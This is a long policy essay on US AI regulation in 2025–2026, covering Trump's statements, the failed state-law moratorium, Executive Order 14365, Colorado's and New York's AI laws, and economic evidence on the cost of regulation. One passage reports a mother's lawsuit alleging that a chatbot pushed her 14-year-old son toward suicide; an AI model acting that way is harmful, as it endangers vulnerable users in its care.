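Trump's account of the companies' motives also conflicted with that of his own advisers. Sacks and Vance had argued that leading companies wanted regulation because it would protect them from competitors. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". A particular rule might protect the leading companies or bankrupt them, but it could not do both.

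In the same posts, Trump boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. ABC News noted that the government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. Banning a product because it might be harmful is a stronger precaution than anything in Biden's order.

### Guardrails, within limits

On 4 October, three weeks after the "hoax" posts, Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". He had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) lists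 Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as members. The force was to consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies, Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. Trump's choice of his intelligence chief to study the risks suggests that he did not really think they were invented.

In an interview that Reuters reported on 9 November, CBS asked Trump whether America should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. He said the risks were manageable, he did not "mind guardrails" and he was open to working with Democrats on them. His condition was that regulation must not put the country in "a deep second position". Taken literally, this condition is much looser than the "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance he demanded at the front of the Action Plan, and a 30-day test would easily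 meet it. But he did not name a guardrail he would accept.

Ten days later, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he called AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Reports differ on what kind of regulation he then rejected. Business Standard quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026), drawing on the news agency AFP, has "any form of globalist regulation". The first wording would rule out strong laws at home, while the second would mainly repeat the American position at the G20 and better suits a speech to foreign leaders. In both versions he also opposed "anything to control and stifle" the technology, so the safest reading is that he would tolerate measures that companies could accept.

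By early December 2026, the administration wanted to examine powerful models before release and had shown that it could act against one. But no standing law yet set out developers' obligations in advance.

### The five questions

| | The Action Plan, July 2025 | Trump, September to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss named | Global dominance in AI, with its economic and military benefits | The lead over China |
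| Who would bear it | American workers and companies, and allies who might come to depend on rivals | The United States |
| Ranked above harm from AI? | No | Yes in September, when he called the harm a hoax. Not clearly in November |
| Motive ascribed to the cautious | Cultural agendas, in the case of some international bodies | A conspiracy, which he accused Democrats of stoking |
| Legal act | Three executive orders, and later the end of the order against Rytr | A task force, but no binding duty to test models |

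## The attempts to stop US states from regulating AI

Congress has never passed a comprehensive AI law, so most American rules written for AI come from the states. Legislators introduced AI bills in all 50 states in 2025, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Trump could revoke Biden's order himself, but he could not cancel a law passed by California or Colorado. People who thought state rules endangered the country's lead in AI therefore needed Congress, and in 2025 they asked it twice to block state regulation.

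They were asking for preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can bar states from regulating a subject at all. An executive order only instructs federal agencies, which can sometimes preempt state law through regulation, but only with authority from Congress. Congress can also attach conditions to federal grants, and a state that refuses them keeps its law but loses the money.

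### The hearing of May 2025

On 8 May 2025 Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". In the committee's announcement, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th*, he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

At the hearing, Cruz presented a choice between entrepreneurial freedom and "the command and control policies of Europe", according to a transcript from Tech Policy Press. He recommended Congress's approach to the early internet, including a "10-year internet tax moratorium" in 1998 that kept state laws from breaking up online commerce. Sam Altman of OpenAI, a witness, told him it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". Afterwards Cruz told Fox Business (*China winning AI race would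 be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*) that the American and European economies had been about equal when Bill Clinton took office and America's was now 50% larger.

Like Draghi's figures, this comparison shows a gap but not its cause. The precedent also supports Cruz's case less than he suggested. Congress set the 1998 moratorium for three years and renewed it several times before making it permanent in 2016. It stopped states from taxing internet access and from singling out online sales for special taxes, but states could still protect consumers online. An AI moratorium on that model would have been much narrower than the one Congress considered.

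Cruz came close to claiming that caution is the greater danger when he said that losing the race would be "devastating for global values", because China would use AI for surveillance and control. The Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both* presents these remarks as a case for managing risk as well as accelerating. The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) reported that the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, planned advertisements recalling earlier warnings by Cruz and other conservatives about superhuman AI "going rogue".

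### From a flat ban to a condition on broadband money

Three days after the hearing, House Republicans published their part of Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have barred state and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Markup (2025) found that in California the ban would have made more than 20 laws from the previous year unenforceable and threatened another 30 bills.

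The House narrowed the text slightly before passing the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May. As IAPP reported, the final version exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties. Jeff Merkley, a Democratic senator from Oregon, complained in the Congressional Record's *AI Civil Rights Act* (2025) that Republicans had buried the ban nearly 300 pages into the bill and had proposed no plan for the risks.

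The proposal to block state AI laws was put in a budget bill because a bill of this kind needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. But the Senate's Byrd rule limits such bills to budget matters, and a plain ban on state laws would have been hard to defend as a budget matter.

Cruz therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. His committee's version, published on 5 June, would have added $500 million for AI infrastructure to the federal broadband programme and let the commerce secretary withhold that money from states that regulated AI models. The Senate's parliamentarian accepted this after the committee clarified that the condition would not apply to the programme's existing $42 billion, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

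On that reading the condition was weak, because $500 million split evenly is $10 million a state, which California or New York could have given up to keep their AI laws. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans still feared for their states' internet grants. Rural states had the most reason to worry.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was specifically concerned about her state's ELVIS Act, which the country music industry had backed and which restricts the use of AI to copy a performer's voice. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and spare "generally applicable" laws on matters such as child safety and a person's voice or likeness, provided those laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

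Under that proviso, a company could have argued in court that a law against cloning voices placed an undue burden on AI, because such a law burdens AI on purpose. The Institute for Law and AI warned of more litigation and thought the wording would fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Neil Chilson, who had criticised Biden's order before Congress, thought the broader exemption made those laws more likely to survive. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, called the deal "just another giveaway to tech companies" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*.

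Blackburn withdrew on Monday night and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the whole provision. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 at 4:24 the next morning, 1 July (Senate Press Gallery, 2025). Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it.

The margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz voted to remove the provision, and supporters had little reason to defend it once it had lost. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, said that hours earlier it had looked as though it might survive (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Cruz thought the compromise could have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support.

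### Who broke with the claim

The moratorium was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

Many of the moratorium's opponents were Republicans. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary, led a majority of the party's governors in signing a letter against it. Republican attorneys general and state legislators objected too. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky thought the moratorium was federal overreach that would stop states from experimenting. The Writers Guild of America East also campaigned against it.

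Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also wrote to Congress. One was Megan Garcia, who has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote that a moratorium would give companies a licence to sell dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability".

Few of these people disputed that America was competing with China. They complained that Congress had done nothing about harms their states were already addressing. Blackburn told the Senate that the states had passed the legislation Congress had not.

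Adam Thierer argues against precaution partly on the grounds that nobody sees the people a blocked product would have helped. This hurt the moratorium's supporters politically, because they could offer only a forecast about China, while Garcia could describe what had happened to her son. The moratorium's breadth made this worse, because critics had developed the claim mainly to oppose duties on developers of frontier models, and the moratorium extended it to laws on deepfakes, child safety and country singers. The vote is therefore weak evidence of how senators would have treated a moratorium limited to frontier safety laws.

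Cruz blamed China, Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups" who wanted "woke AI", saying they had hated the moratorium. He did not mention the Republican governors.

### The executive order of December 2025

In September 2025 Cruz proposed a new framework for AI policy, and in November Republicans were again looking for votes to block state AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. House leaders considered adding the measure to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. They dropped the plan in early December after objections from both parties.

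On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that the United States was in a race "with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win. He gave three objections to state laws: fifty sets of rules are hard to follow, particularly for startups; some laws make developers build "ideological bias" into their models; and some reach beyond the state's own borders. He singled out only Colorado's law.

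The order set several agencies to work:

- The attorney general had 30 days to create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- States on that list would lose access to some broadband money, the part left over after paying to build networks, as far as federal law allowed.
- Other agencies had to consider withholding discretionary grants from states that would not agree to suspend such laws.
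- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national reporting standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrode state laws.

Trump also told his advisers to draft a law for Congress. The draft could not propose to preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centres, or rules on a state's own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions addressed some of the objections from the summer, but they applied only to the draft, so the order did not stop the new task force from suing over a child-safety law.

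The broadband condition resembled the one the Senate had removed five months earlier. It might have been harsher, since S&P Global Market Intelligence estimated that billions of dollars were at stake. Its legal basis was weaker, because a president generally cannot add conditions to a grant without authorisation from Congress. The argument about state borders has also become harder to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a Californian law on pork sales that mostly affected farmers in other states.

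### The argument for one national rule

The best argument for preemption, which doesn't depend on competition with China, is that differing state laws burden small companies more than large ones. Each new law has a fixed cost, because someone has to read it, decide whether it applies and document compliance. If that costs $20,000 a state, a company selling hiring software in 30 states spends $600,000. That is a fifth of revenue for a firm that brings in $3 million, but a negligible amount for Microsoft. Kratsios made this point at a Senate hearing in September 2025, calling the varying laws "anti-innovation" and saying they gave "more power" to companies with the resources to comply (Roll Call, 2025).

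The argument also has a democratic version. A developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rule for the whole country, and voters in Texas have no say over California's legislature.

Supporters of blocking state AI laws sometimes overstated how many there were. Thierer spoke of a "growing patchwork of over 1,000 AI-related laws", but Reason counted nearly 100 laws in force and nearly 1,000 more pending. Most bills never pass. Many of the laws that pass cover different subjects, such as election deepfakes or a state's own use of AI, so a company that makes hiring software can ignore them.

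State laws can also differ without conflicting. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most safety incidents, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. A company can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. Two laws would conflict if one required something the other prohibited, but supporters of the moratorium rarely gave an example of this. Frontier laws also apply mostly to very large developers, so the argument about small firms applies much better to laws on hiring, lending and housing.

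Opponents replied that banning state rules would not create national ones. New America's *‘Big Beautiful’ Reconciliation Bill Will Upend States’ Bottom-Up AI Governance* objected that no federal framework existed to replace the state laws. This slightly overstates the gap, because fraud, negligence and civil rights law would still have applied to AI. But no developer would have had to test a frontier model or publish a safety plan.

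A moratorium could also make a federal law less likely. While states are passing their own AI laws, companies have a reason to accept national duties in exchange for uniformity. Under a ten-year ban, they would already have that uniformity, and opponents of regulation could get what they want by preventing a vote in Congress. This seems to me the strongest objection to the 2025 moratorium, but it does not apply to a law that sets a national standard and preempts state laws at the same time.

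### Colorado's retreat

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI, SB 205, in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems, those that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, insurance or medical care. The law required developers of these systems and businesses using them to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which a system unlawfully disadvantages people because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Businesses using the systems also had to run risk-management programmes and assess each system's effects every year.

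None of these duties ever applied. Colorado postponed the start date from February 2026 to 30 June, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. It was the department's first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Three days later a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, Scace (2026) reported in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*.

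The government challenged an exemption for systems that companies used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, arguing that it allowed unequal treatment without the justification the Constitution requires. Its case had little to do with the cost of compliance. Harmeet Dhillon, an assistant attorney general, spoke of "woke DEI ideology". The campaign against Biden's order had also mixed economic and political complaints.

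On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 189. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) explain in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* that the new act drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk programmes and the annual assessments. Businesses must instead tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision. Someone who is turned down can ask for an explanation, correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision. Existing discrimination law still applies, and the new act covers some simpler software that the old one did not.

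Colorado already had doubts about its 2024 law when the lawsuit added pressure to retreat. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports that legislators had been working on revisions since 2024. They had also delayed the law before Trump's order. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both acts, called the first "pretty aggressive" and said he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead of my time".

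SB 189 takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). In October 2026, Crenshaw (2026) asked Colorado on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve more months after the final rules appear, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. He also complained that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs. That criticism is fair, since the law's supporters and opponents have argued about cost for two years. Consumer groups, including EPIC, asked for stronger rules.

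### New York goes ahead

New York's legislature, by contrast, passed the RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier AI, in June 2025, while Congress was considering the moratorium. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, about a week after Trump's order threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of funds.

Hochul first negotiated changes that brought the act close to SB 53. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, and a new state office will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, instead of the $10 million and $30 million the legislature had wanted. She also removed a ban on risky releases similar to the one in SB 1047. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker.

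The changes weaken the argument that state laws form a patchwork, at least for frontier models, because New York copied much of California's law. They also suggest that industry's complaints about burden influenced the states more than the threat of preemption did, since Hochul accepted a lighter law but refused to go without one.

### Lawsuits, money and bills in late 2026

The attorney general created the litigation task force in January 2026. The Commerce Department's list was due on 11 March, and the broadband restrictions depended on it. Axios covered the Colorado case six weeks after that deadline and mentioned the list only as something the department had been due to publish. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal against state AI laws in July still cited Colorado's original act, which the state had already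 repealed.

The administration also opposed Minnesota's ban on "nudification" apps like those the EU outlawed in its Digital Omnibus. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI's lawsuit against the ban, Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The ruling did not settle whether the ban violates free speech. xAI appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. A ban on fake nudes seems unlikely to affect America's lead over China in AI, so the case shows how far the campaign had moved from that concern.

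Supporters of preemption in Congress began to offer something in return. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, unions and consumer groups objected, and a safety group thought it did too little about advanced AI.

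Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would override state AI laws but give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). No state law gives a government that power over frontier models, and the bill that came closest was SB 1047.

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws. The company conceded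 that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Anthropic had opposed the ten-year moratorium, so the draft raises Vance's question of whom a rule benefits. But the company's position is consistent if it was objecting in 2025 to preemption without a federal standard.

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026, but the proposals had changed a great deal in eighteen months. In 2025 supporters of preemption asked states to give up their laws in return for nothing or a share of $500 million. By late 2026 the main proposals included audits, a duty of care or a power to stop a release, and the dispute was over whether that was enough.

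### The five questions

Cruz and Trump both warned that state regulation could make the US lose the AI race to China. In their arguments, conflicting laws would burden startups, and losing the race would harm the whole country. Cruz called a Chinese victory catastrophic but also spoke of managing AI's risks, and Trump's order asked for a national framework that protected children and copyright. Both claimed that caution could do great harm, but neither compared that harm with the harm AI might do.

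Supporters of blocking state AI laws attacked their opponents' motives. Cruz accused opponents of wanting "woke AI", and Trump accused states of forcing ideology into models. Sacks had already accused Anthropic of frightening states into regulating.

The legal results were an executive order, a task force and two interventions in court. The claim helped persuade a one-vote majority in the House, but Congress never passed a statute that stopped a state from regulating AI.

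## What the evidence says about the cost of caution

Opponents of AI rules in Sacramento, Washington and Brussels predicted that regulation would reduce innovation. CERRE's *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2026) observes that Europe's worries about competitiveness have intensified the debate. Economists have had little chance to test the prediction on AI rules, because Colorado's first AI law never took effect, the EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk systems, and California's SB 53 is less than a year old. They have tested similar predictions about older laws, and the best evidence still comes from privacy and labour law.

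### Apps and startups after the GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 25 May 2018. It covers any company that processes the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based. It gives people rights to see, correct and erase the data companies hold about them, and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%. In a separate survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built.

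The number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the number of launches, so the lost apps included many that users would have wanted. Developers cannot reliably tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that discourages half of all launches may prevent almost half of the future successes. Janßen and colleagues estimated that users would eventually lose 32% of their consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay for them.

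Because the GDPR applies worldwide, the study had no clear group of unaffected apps for comparison. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google had begun its first large removal of outdated apps at about the same time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared from the Play Store in one day, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no similar drop. Google's removals therefore probably explain many of the disappearances.

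The Oxford researchers' strongest objection explains the fall in new apps less well, because launches also fell by about half on Apple's store. The estimated loss to users depends mainly on that fall, so the objection does little to weaken it. But launches had begun to fall before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues thought developers were anticipating the law, though a maturing market could have produced the same pattern. Their estimate also leaves out any benefit from better privacy that users do not take into account when they choose apps.

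Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, made a better comparison. They measured how venture capital deals changed in the EU after the GDPR took effect and subtracted the change in the United States over the same period. Relative to American startups, European ones made 17.6% fewer deals a week and raised 39.6% less money per deal on average. These figures cover only the first four months under the law.

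The published version used data from January 2014 to April 2019. It found 26.1% fewer monthly deals relative to the United States, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The effects were larger for young companies and those that relied heavily on data, and larger in the first six months than in the next six.

This method can exaggerate the damage. If an investor moves $10 million from a startup in Berlin to one in Boston, Europe loses $10 million, but the gap between Europe and the United States grows by $20 million. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, which makes exaggeration less of a concern. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) later found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that American investors in particular had pulled back. In the European industries most exposed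 to data rules, funding rounds with American but no EU investors fell by 19.2% in relative terms.

The GDPR very probably reduced investment in European startups for at least a year. These studies all use data that end in 2019, so they cannot show whether the investors came back. They are most relevant to AI laws that cover ordinary businesses, such as Colorado's original act or the EU's rules on hiring software. They are much less relevant to SB 53, which mainly covers very large developers.

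### French companies that stayed small

A French company with 50 or more employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and meet several other requirements. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, uses the 50-employee threshold to study whether regulation discourages companies from inventing things.

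Aghion and colleagues found that the share of innovative companies drops sharply just below 50 employees. Companies usually innovated more when their export markets grew, but those just below the threshold responded much less, apparently because growth would have brought them under the rules that apply from 50 employees. They estimated that the rules work like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

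Losing a tenth of a percentage point of annual growth would leave the economy about 9% smaller after a century. The study is the best evidence here that an ordinary rule can do lasting damage. However, the harm was confined to patents for incremental improvements. Companies still pursued radical inventions, perhaps because a company that is going to cross the threshold would rather cross it by a wide margin. Some other studies have found that labour protections *increase* innovation, possibly because employees put more effort into new ideas when their employer cannot easily dismiss them.

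The French results also point to a problem with exempting small companies, the usual remedy for burdensome rules. An exemption helps companies below the threshold but gives them a reason to stay there. SB 53's revenue threshold could in theory have this effect, but a company approaching $500 million in revenue would be unlikely to give up growth to avoid publishing a safety framework.

### Europe's other disadvantages

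Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, argues that Europe's strict digital rules do not explain why its technology industry is so far behind America's. She attributes the gap to Europe's fragmented market and to America's easier access to capital, more forgiving bankruptcy law and greater success in attracting skilled people from abroad.

The GDPR studies are compatible with this argument, because a rule can reduce investment considerably and still explain little of a very large gap. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* puts private investment in AI in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain, which kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU. If those rules had cut British AI investment by 26%, the fall in European deals relative to America, Britain would have attracted about $6.1 billion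 without them. The United States would still have attracted about 18 times as much, though its economy is only about eight times as large as Britain's.

The three countries' positions also did not match the strictness of their AI rules. China had binding rules for public chatbots, while Britain had no general AI law. The figures leave out government money, which matters a lot in China, and three countries are too few to prove anything. But the figures make it hard to attribute America's lead simply to light regulation.

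Bradford's argument also has a weakness, because Europe was regulating data long before the GDPR. Jia and colleagues cite research showing that online advertising became less effective after an earlier EU privacy directive. Regulation may therefore have contributed to the gap even before the GDPR. It could also have worsened Europe's other problems, for instance by discouraging American investors who might have made up for its shortage of capital.

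### How a 1% assumption became 40,000 jobs

The Encina study of SB 1047 did not estimate how much business California would lose. The Common Sense Institute (2025), a Colorado research group that supports free enterprise, estimated the economic effects of that state's first AI law. Its best-known forecast was that, because of the law, Colorado would have about 40,000 fewer jobs and nearly $7 billion less economic output in 2030.

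The institute used a standard model of the regional economy, which can estimate how a given cost affects prices, investment and employment. But the institute had to assume how large that cost was, and the several assumptions it tried gave very different results.

| Assumption about the law's effect | Jobs lost in 2030 |
|---|---|
| New venture investment falls by 17% | 328 |
| New venture investment falls by 39.6% | 764 |
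| Spending on personnel technology rises by 10% | 1,480 |
| The technology sector contributes 40% less to growth | 30,359 |
| Production costs rise by 1% in six industries | About 40,000 |

The figure of 40,000 jobs rests on the assumption that a law on AI in important decisions would raise production costs by 1% in finance, housing, healthcare, education, insurance and legal services. The 1% applies to everything these industries spend, including nurses' wages, medicines and heating, so a hospital with yearly costs of $500 million would have to spend an extra $5 million a year. The institute called the 1% "highly conservative", but it had not measured any company's compliance costs and chose the number partly because it had so little data.

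The institute itself estimated that the law would directly cost the personnel departments of all employers in the state no more than $99.4 million a year, which suggests that 1% is high. If jobs fall roughly in proportion to costs, a loss of 40,000 jobs implies a cost of $2.7 billion, about 27 times as large. The law also had requirements unrelated to personnel decisions, so the true cost could have been well above $99.4 million, but the institute gave no evidence that it would approach $2.7 billion.

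The estimate of 30,359 lost jobs uses a figure of 40%, which comes from Jia and colleagues' finding that the average European venture deal shrank by 39.6% in the first months of the GDPR. The institute applied that percentage to the Colorado technology sector's entire contribution to growth, although the finding was about venture investment. When the institute applied it only to venture investment, the estimated loss was 764 jobs.

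In November, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) extended the forecast to the whole country for the US Chamber of Commerce. They wrote that similar laws nationwide might eliminate 92,000 jobs by slowing small companies' investment in AI. They also gave a much larger estimate, a loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP by 2030, based on a 1% fall in productivity that they said the Common Sense Institute "projects". But the institute had taken the 1% from a James Madison Institute study of Florida and described it as an assumption, and none of the three organisations had measured it.

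Crenshaw and Richards also cited a survey in which 65% of small businesses worried about the cost of conflicting state laws. A third said they would use AI less if they had to comply with rules like those in Colorado and California. These answers are evidence that owners expect a burden, but people often adapt to rules more easily than they predict.

Because the original law never applied, nobody can check the forecasts against what happened. A June opinion article in the Colorado Sun, *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), still repeated the estimates of 30,000 jobs and $5.5 billion in lost GDP. It also cited a report by the Colorado Chamber Foundation that the law's passage had helped cause technology companies to leave. That is possible, since companies plan around laws they expect, but their departures would be evidence about the effect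 of uncertainty more than the cost of compliance.

### What the greater-danger claim must show

Even an accurate estimate of a rule's cost has to be weighed against the harm the rule might prevent. An example with invented figures shows what this comparison depends on.

Suppose AI makes each year's output 1% higher than it would otherwise be, and a catastrophe would cost as much as 100 years of output. A rule that delays AI by six months loses 1% of half a year's output, or 0.005 years of output. That is one 20,000th of what a catastrophe would cost, so the rule is worth having if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 20,000, or 0.005 percentage points.

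The table gives the break-even point for larger and longer losses.

| | AI would raise output by 1% | AI would double output |
|---|---|---|
| The rule delays the gain by six months | 0.005 points | 0.5 points |
| The rule loses the gain for 100 years | 1 point | 100 points |

No rule can cut a risk by more than 100 percentage points, so on these figures a rule that prevented output from doubling for a century could not be worth its cost. This slightly overstates the case against caution, because a catastrophe might also destroy the doubled output. In that case, a rule that eliminated the risk would be worth having if the risk was above 50%.

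The claim that caution is the greater danger therefore holds only if caution causes a loss that is both large and permanent, like the one Vance warned of in Paris. A delay of a few months is a weak argument against a safety rule unless its effects are irreversible.

A small but lasting effect on growth can also matter more than a delay. If an AI rule slowed growth as much as Aghion and colleagues think French labour rules do, the economy would lose almost five years of output over a century. The rule would have to cut the chance of catastrophe by nearly 5 percentage points to make up for that loss. A reporting duty for a few developers is very unlikely to do that much damage, but a law covering every use of AI might do some of it.

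The case for safety rules also lacks evidence. A rule that doesn't reduce the risk isn't worth even a small cost. One in 20,000 is a low threshold, but a rule still has to meet it, and nobody has measured how much SB 1047 or SB 53 would reduce the chance of catastrophe.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, asks how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. In the simplest version of his model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it brings a 1% chance that everyone dies. Jones called his risk figures "completely made up" and used them to find out what the answer depends on.

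A society should keep using AI as long as the extra growth is worth more than the lives at risk. In symbols, it should continue while

*v* < *g* / *δ*

where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, and *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, *g* / *δ* is 10, and the gamble is worth starting. As people grow richer, *v* rises because they have more to lose. They should stop when it reaches 10.

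How long society should use AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people, which economists describe with a number called *γ* (gamma). When *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Society should then use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When *γ* is 2, extra money loses its value faster, and society should stop after four and a half years, when it would be 57% richer and would have accepted a 4% risk of extinction. But if the yearly risk is 2%, *g* / *δ* is only 5, and society should not start at all in either case.

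In a second version of the model, society faces the whole risk once, when it adopts AI. Jones calculated the highest risk worth accepting for each of several possible benefits.

| Benefit from AI | *γ* close to 1 | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Unlimited consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

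When *γ* is 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling, so even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because extra years of life do not lose their value in the model as extra money does. Halving a death rate of 1% a year, for example, would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. This supports Andreessen's argument that slowing AI causes deaths better than anything in his manifesto does.

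However, these limits apply to a choice between adopting AI at a given risk and never adopting it. Most safety rules would delay or change a system, and Jones notes that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be reduced. Houlden's *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* adds pauses to the model. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden found that a pause was the best choice under some assumptions.

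Waiting could still do terrible harm. If AI would immediately cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, a six-month delay would cause extra deaths equal to about 0.25% of the population, or some 20 million people worldwide. But if the delay cut the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.25 percentage points, it would save more lives on average than it lost. That threshold is 50 times higher than the one for a 1% gain in output, so anyone who expects AI to cure major diseases soon has good reason to want any delay to be short.

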